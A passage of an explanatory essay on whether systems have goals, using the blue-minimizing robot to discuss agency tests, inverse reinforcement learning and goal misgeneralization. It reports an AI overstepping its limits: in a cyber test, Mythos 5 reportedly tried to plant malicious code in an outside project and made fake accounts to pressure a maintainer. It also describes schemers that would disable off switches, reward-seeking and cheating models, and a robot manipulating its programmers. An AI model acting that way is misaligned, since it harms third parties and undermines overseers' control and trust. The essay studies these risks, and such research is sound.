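where *M*(agent) is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over the goals the system might have, and *M*(device) is its probability averaged over the rules it might follow.

Evidence from the hologram room adds up over repeated visits. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine with the fixed rule fires at the hologram with probability 0.99 on each visit. A blue-minimizer that understands projectors does so with probability 0.2, because it usually shoots the projector instead. One shot at the hologram is then 0.99/0.2 = 4.95 times as likely under the rule. If the visits are independent, five shots in five visits favor the rule by 4.95⁵, or about 3,000 to 1. A watcher who initially thought a blue-minimizer was 100 times as likely as the rule would now think the rule was about 30 times as likely. In an ordinary room with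 a blue chair, both machines fire equally often, so the ratio is 1 and repeated visits don't change the watcher's odds.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the 0.2 stands for a one-in-five chance that the blue-minimizer has never understood what a projector does. A machine that hasn't understood this will shoot the hologram on every visit, so the watcher learns almost nothing new from the fifth visit, and the odds stay at about 5 to 1.

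In 2011, Wei Dai, a commenter on the robot post, described a machine that chooses its actions for their results and still behaves exactly like Alexander's robot. It models the world as a flat grid of colored cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change color, and prefers to have fewer blue cells. No number of hologram tests could tell the two machines apart, so an observer would have to examine how they work inside.

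Orseau and colleagues tried their calculation on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. The possible rules determined each move from the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device because the rule predicted its moves better, though one might say that it wanted to avoid walls. The blue-minimizing robot is the same kind of case.

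Whether something looks like an agent can also depend on which goals the watcher allows. One triangle set off towards one balloon and then went to another. Its path looked more like a device's if agents had to keep a single goal, but overwhelmingly like an agent's once the team let agents change goals occasionally. That seems reasonable for a triangle that changes course once, but a watcher who allowed enough changes could make anything look like an agent, which is the overfitting Alexander complained about.

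### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such a calculation considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, and a watcher might mistake it for an agent. The paper proposes defining an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

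In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the ice then gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four, it does better by choosing left, even though the cheese is as likely as before to be on the right. If the mouse learns about the ice and switches, it is choosing for the sake of the cheese, but if it keeps choosing right, it was following a rule that used to work.

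For the blue robot, the equivalent is a room full of blue goo that grows when a laser hits it. The robot keeps firing, so by this definition it is not an agent. Its makers would have written a different program if they had known about the goo, so the robot together with Homeland Security is an agent. Kenton and colleagues, disagreeing with Kennaway, conclude that a thermostat is likewise an agent only when considered together with its designers. It doesn't adapt if someone swaps the heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had expected the swap. This definition makes Alexander's "confusion of levels" testable, and of all the proposals it fits his argument best.

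The definition requires that the system can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning process that trains a policy is an agent, but the trained policy generally is not, because it can no longer adapt. This conclusion is less clear for a language model, which can read about a change in its instructions and act on it without further training.

A reader of the robot post had sketched a similar idea in 2011. He suggested that an outcome is a system's goal to the extent that an action's effect on the outcome helps explain why the system took that action. By this test the action itself can't be the goal, since "it did this in order to do this" explains nothing. This rules out the utility function that gives the robot a point for each frame in which it follows its program.

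MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a score instead of a yes or no. They first build a family of models that pursue a given utility function with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. They then take the model that predicts the system best and ask how much better it does than random guessing. For a single choice between two options, the score is

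MEG = E[ln *p*(action)] − ln ½

where *p*(action) is the probability that the best model gave to what the system did, E is the average over many trials, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum.

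Suppose, again as an illustration, that the blue robot has two options in each room and the utility function is minus the number of blue things. In a room with a blue chair and a gray box, it always shoots the chair and scores 0.69. In the hologram room, it always shoots the hologram and never the projector. It also scores 0.69 there, because the measure gives the maximum score even to a system that reliably does the worst thing, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make such scores negative. If the robot spends half its time in each room, its score drops to 0, because assuming that it wants less blue predicts its choices correctly in one room and incorrectly in the other, which is no better than guessing.

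The robot's program is the same throughout, and only the mixture of rooms has changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behavior when conditions change. They also warn that the score depends on what the utility function is about. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the outcome. They think examining a system's mechanism could have advantages on both points, but that behavior is easier to study for now.

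### Tests on language models

A language model can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their team, which included Shah, defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

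GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" estimates a model's full ability by testing it on each part of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in those tests. A model that builds poor towers can still score 1 for goal-directedness if they are the best it can build.

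The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with a typical error of 10 percent of the block's height. It could measure any number of times. For an 8-centimeter block, the typical error is 0.8 centimeters, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers as equal in height as possible, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia passages during the task.

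The team tested eight models in March and April 2025. The models took many more measurements of a block when measuring was the only task than when it was the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. None of the models clearly reached a perfect score on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when it also had to plan one, which lowered its score. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

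The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects some property of the model, though it is less certain which property. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring may be serving another goal. Much more capable models have since replaced all eight.

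The robot with the side module shows that measuring an agent's ability in parts requires first deciding what belongs to the agent. Questioned on its own, the module would say to shoot the projector, but in the room the robot shoots the hologram. If the module's knowledge counts as part of the robot's ability, the robot gets the worst possible score. If it doesn't count, because the module has no control over the laser, the robot is doing everything it can.

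*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavior with internal evidence. When researchers changed a language model agent's environment without changing the task's difficulty, the agent behaved much the same, as one would expect if it were pursuing the goal. But goal-like cues unrelated to the task did affect its behavior. The researchers also used probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations, to test whether the agent's activations carried goal-relevant information before and after it reasoned. A probe might distinguish Wei Dai's machine from Alexander's, because only one of them contains a grid of colored cells. But it could give a misleading result for the side module, which contains an excellent representation of the projector that has no effect on the laser. To rule that out,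 researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether the behavior changes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared a model's behavior with the reasons it gave. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into an outside software project. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

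Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. If that belief explained the attacks, the model should have held back when it recognized that real people would be harmed. But it frequently attacked in situations where it told researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

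These replays count against the model's stated reason, though not decisively, since its answer to a direct question may differ from what it assumed while working on the task. They don't show whether it was pursuing a goal or following a habit from training. The original incident is better evidence on that question. When the model needed someone to accept its code, it created fake accounts to put pressure on the person who maintained the software. The commenters of 2011 asked for this ability to find a new means when the first one stalls, and the blue robot never shows it. The test in *Discovering Agents* would add a replay in which the model learns that the attack can no longer help it get the data. If it wanted the data, it should then stop. If it carried on, it would look much more like the robot shooting at the hologram.

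## Learning values from behavior

Value learning means working out what a person or system values, usually from behavior, so that a machine can act on those values. Alexander's robot is a poor subject for this because it has no values to find. In the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai argued that value learning is hard even when the system does pursue a goal.

### What does the grid robot want?

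Wei Dai accepted that humans, unlike Alexander's robot, choose at least some of their actions for their consequences. His own grid robot does too, since it prefers to have fewer blue cells. But the real world has no cells with intrinsic colors, so he asked what the grid robot "actually wants" there.

Suppose an engineer replaces the grid with a physicist's model, in which surfaces reflect light of different wavelengths. A blue chair under a red lamp reflects hardly any light and looks black. If "blue" now means blue light reaching the camera, the robot could achieve its goal by turning off the lights. If it means a type of surface, the robot should keep shooting blue chairs in the dark. The utility function is defined only over grid cells, so it doesn't determine which meaning is correct. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.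 When an agent upgrades its model of the world, its old goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this before it can plan.

The commenter steven0461 replied that nobody, least of all the robot, needs to care what the robot actually wants. People do care what they want, he argued, and their extra mental structure lets others ask them about it. If his own picture of the world changed like this, he would say that he had some guesses but would like to defer to a smarter version of himself. He took extrapolating a person's preferences to mean asking a system that the person would trust to answer, rather than guessing what their behavior aims at and pursuing that aim more effectively.

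Another commenter imagined a robot programmed to give this answer. When asked what it wants, it makes a speech about deferring to a wiser version of itself, then goes back to zapping blue objects. The speech is just more behavior, so it can't show that the robot has the extra structure. This is a good objection to a machine that believes what people say they want, but it is weaker against steven0461's view of people, because their reflection sometimes changes what they do. A reader also pointed out that philosophical intuitions differ between people much more than basic desires do, so values found by asking people would vary widely.

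### Framing effects

Luke Muehlhauser, who also wrote on LessWrong, took up the puzzle in August 2011 with evidence about how people make choices. His main example was a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of those who read this description, 72 percent chose the certain program. A second group read that 400 people would die under the same program, and 22 percent chose it.

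A machine that learned values from these choices would infer that people prefer the certain program when the question mentions saving and the gamble when it mentions dying. It can't act on both preferences, because the two questions describe the same programs.

Muehlhauser also drew on the work of the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher. Blue jeans reflect about a million times more light in sunshine than in a windowless room, but they look the same because cells in the retina encode differences from the average brightness and discard the absolute level. Some brain areas also encode value relative to a reference point. Muehlhauser thought this made it less clear in what sense people want objective states of affairs.

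This part of Muehlhauser's case is weaker. One reader replied that the brain ignores the lighting so that it can track what matters, the jeans. Another pointed out that people care whether they have $2 or $2 million in the bank, though no nerve connects them to the bank's computers. Muehlhauser then softened his wording from a "problem" for theories of human values to a "constraint" on them.

The framing experiment is still a problem for proposals to extrapolate human values, in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. At least one of the two majorities must be responding to the wording, so someone has to decide which choices were mistakes before anything about values can be learned from them.

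### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't settle which choices are mistakes. They were studying inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, to explain them. Most such methods assume that people maximize their reward, perhaps with random slips. Because people also make systematic mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann divide the explanation into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A pair explains a policy π if

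*p*(*R*) = π

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, any reward function can explain any policy, given the right planner. (The proof takes one line: let the planner produce that policy whatever reward function it receives.)

At least three pairs explain the blue robot:

| Planner | Reward | Choice in the hologram room |
|---|---|---|
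| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for firing at blue-looking pixels, or for holding fire if there are none; 0 for anything else | The hologram scores 1 and the projector 0, so it shoots the hologram |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for firing at blue-looking pixels, or for holding fire if there are none; 0 for anything else | The hologram scores −1 and the projector 0, so it shoots the hologram |
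| Seeks the highest reward, but mistakes anything that looks blue for a solid blue object that a laser can destroy | Minus the number of blue things left | It expects 0 from shooting the hologram and −1 from shooting the projector, so it shoots the hologram |

All three explanations also predict that the robot will shoot blue chairs, blue mirrors and, once somebody fits the inverting lens, yellow things. But they have conflicting implications for anyone who wants to help the robot. If the robot is a perfect maximizer, it is already doing as well as possible and the helper should leave it alone. If it is a perfect minimizer, every shot is the worst thing it could do, so the helper should stop it. If it is a blundering blue-minimizer, the helper should shoot the projector.

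A helper that picks the wrong reward function can do very badly. Suppose that under some reward function the best possible result is worth 1, the worst is worth −1, and the helper's plan earns *v*. The plan falls short of the best by 1 − *v*. If the true reward function is the exact negative of this one, the plan earns −*v* and falls short by 1 + *v*. The two shortfalls add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more, which is half of the largest possible shortfall.

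The same ambiguity can arise with people. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She might call because she wants his money and, judging by the cards, thinks four tens are unlikely. She might instead call because she wants to flatter him by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, thinks he has them. The reward functions in these explanations are exact opposites. We could normally tell which explanation is right by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this test already assumes a lot about how people work.

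Preferring the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can produce, does not solve the problem. The policy can be computed from any pair, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The perfect maximizer needs only the policy and a few more lines of code, so it is nearly as simple as a pair can be. Turning any pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so a blue-maximizer that gets everything wrong is about as simple as the blundering blue-minimizer.

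Describing the robot as a blundering blue-minimizer also requires a list of its mistakes. For people, this list would be very long. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of this effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that any reasonable account of a person is more complex than the useless ones.

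Preferring the simplest explanation works well for the blue robot. One of the pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always outputs the robot's program. This pair, which describes Alexander's behavior-executor, is among the simplest, and for this robot it is true. The problem is that preferring simplicity would lead to the same kind of explanation for a person.

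A critic on LessWrong objected that the argument would also stop physicists from using simplicity to divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. Another reader accepted the parallel but thought the argument was more likely to hold for preferences, because it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behavior. This reply seems right, but it makes things worse for value learning, because there may be no true pair to find.

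### Which assumptions would help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions (about what people are likely to want, or what counts as nearly rational) that it can't get from observation. For the robot, assuming the planner is nearly perfect rules out the perfect minimizer. But it also favors the perfect maximizer over the blundering blue-minimizer, because the maximizer makes no mistakes. To get the blundering blue-minimizer, the observer must also assume that the reward depends on things in the world and not on the robot's own actions.

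Rohin Shah tested two assumptions on simulated people in small grid worlds, and described the work on Filan's AI research podcast. When he only required his neural networks to match the people's behavior, they learned a planner and a reward function that together reproduced it. But acting on that reward function earned about zero on average, no better than acting on a random one. One remedy was to start with a planner trained to act optimally, then let it change to fit the behavior. The other was to give the networks the true rewards for some of the tasks, so they could learn the person's biases from those tasks and use them to infer the remaining rewards. Both remedies assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks, and Shah admitted he couldn't say formally what this meant.

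An observer whose model allows only for random slips will still conclude that the robot likes shooting holograms, because independent slips can't plausibly explain a mistake it repeats on every visit to the hologram room. Shah told Filan that such models turn people's systematic mistakes into preferences in the same way.

### Armstrong's improving robot

In 2021 Armstrong returned to the blue robot, imagining it as a surgical robot trained with rewards for blasting blue objects. The robot notices that most of the blue objects are cancer cells stained with dye, but that some healthy cells are blue, some cancer cells are not, and some of the dye floats free. It also gets less reward when it blasts too hard. It concludes that its reward may be a rough approximation of destroying cancer. It then acts cautiously, with all the possible goals in mind, and asks its programmers which one they meant.

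As Armstrong's robot gets smarter, it notices that the programmers' answers are biased, and uses what it knows about its own origins, such as the fact that a surgical team designed it. Eventually it can predict and manipulate the programmers so well that it learns nothing from their answers, and it becomes permanently cautious. Alexander had said the designers' purpose was lost once they turned it into code. Armstrong's robot tries to recover that purpose, though he stressed that designers would have to build in this behavior because it would not arise naturally.

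A commenter who went through the steps thought the robot would notice the correlations more or less by default. Making it cautious seemed possible, but having it ask for clarification looked very hard. The robot's concepts would be abstract statistical patterns, which it would have to explain in a form the programmers could understand. It would also need a rule for when to ask, and a strict rule might make it much less useful. The commenter did not know how anyone would build the later steps, in which the robot keeps revising its goal and corrects for the programmers' biases.

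As one safeguard against the robot gaming its reward, Armstrong wanted it to distrust any stand-in for its goal that worked too well. Another reader questioned this because the robot might have found the feature that really matters, and the safeguard would then make it doubt the right answer.

### The coin at the end of the level

Systems trained by reward have the robot's problem too. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts on the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The team trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random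 places, the agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had called for the same actions, so the rewards couldn't favor one over the other. Langosco and colleagues compare this with inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer can't tell apart two reward functions that have called for the same behavior in every situation so far.

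"Go right" was only a guess at the goal, because the agent might have been heading for the wall. When the team made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the agent's behavior and its internal estimates suggested different goals. In a separate maze experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

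These networks were small, and the results are now several years old. They don't show that the agent had a goal in Alexander's sense, since it could have been following the rule "go right" while having some skill at dodging. But they do show that a correct reward during training doesn't determine what a system will do outside training.

The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 percent of a level could then find them anywhere. This remedy works only if the designers know which two goals they need to separate. Homeland Security, for example, would have had to anticipate hologram projectors to include them in its robot's training.

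Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested the improving robot's first steps on this game. After training with the coin on the right, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without rewards. Their algorithm produced two hypotheses about what had earned the reward during training. It could show a person an image for each hypothesis, and the person would choose the one with the coin. After more training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of new levels, compared with 59.1 percent for an ordinary agent and 55.5 percent for a policy of always moving right. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without human input, got it in 65.4 percent.

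That is a real improvement, and it supports Armstrong and Mindermann's point, since the person's choice supplied information that the training rewards could not. But a coin is easy to tell from a wall, and it would be much harder for a surgical robot to show its programmers the difference between destroying cancer and doing what is best for the patient.

### Same training, different motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris applied similar reasoning to more capable AI in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025. They start from cognitive patterns, which are any computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern tends to survive if it leads to behavior that gets it selected, as when reinforcement learning strengthens patterns whose actions earn reward. They call a pattern a motivation if it favors actions that it predicts will lead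 to some result. They use the word only to predict behavior, without claiming that anything inside the AI looks like a motive.

Suppose Homeland Security trains a robot this way, with an automatic grader that gives it a point for each terrorist it hits. A robot that wants points will do well. So will what Mallen and Shlegeris call a schemer, a robot that wants long-term power and tries to score well because it wants its makers to deploy it. A patchwork of habits, including "shoot what looks blue", may do just as well if it covers every training situation.

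The three robots would behave differently afterwards. In the hologram room, the patchwork shoots the hologram. The robot that wants points shoots whatever it expects a grader to count, while the schemer may look for a way to disable its off switch.

Because the rewards don't determine which of these motives an AI learns, Mallen and Shlegeris look at other considerations. Many possible long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme, which makes schemers more likely. Habits are quicker to run than plans, which favors the patchwork, but a patchwork does badly if training keeps introducing new situations. These considerations don't yield a probability for any of the motives. Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that developers test models before release and could credibly offer high reward for plainly harmful behavior. An AI that wants reward should accept, even though this exposes it, while one that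 wants to stay in use should refuse.

In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen wrote that people often see an AI cheat on its tasks without asking why it cheats. An AI that cheats because it wants reward may find creative new ways to get it as it becomes more capable, while one that cheats out of habits tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike anything it has done before. Mallen also said that the original model left out the effect of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motives. Reflection was the extra structure that steven0461 thought people had and the grid robot lacked.

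*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test for one of these motives. The researchers train a model on invented documents to give it a belief about what its grader prefers, do the same with the opposite belief, and measure how much its behavior differs. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training, and found that these models tended to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. On some coding and alignment tasks, this tendency grew as training went on.

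This is better evidence about motives than good scores in training, because the researchers changed the model's beliefs and saw its behavior change. It still doesn't distinguish an AI that wants reward from a schemer, since a schemer also has a reason to please its grader while it thinks it is in training.
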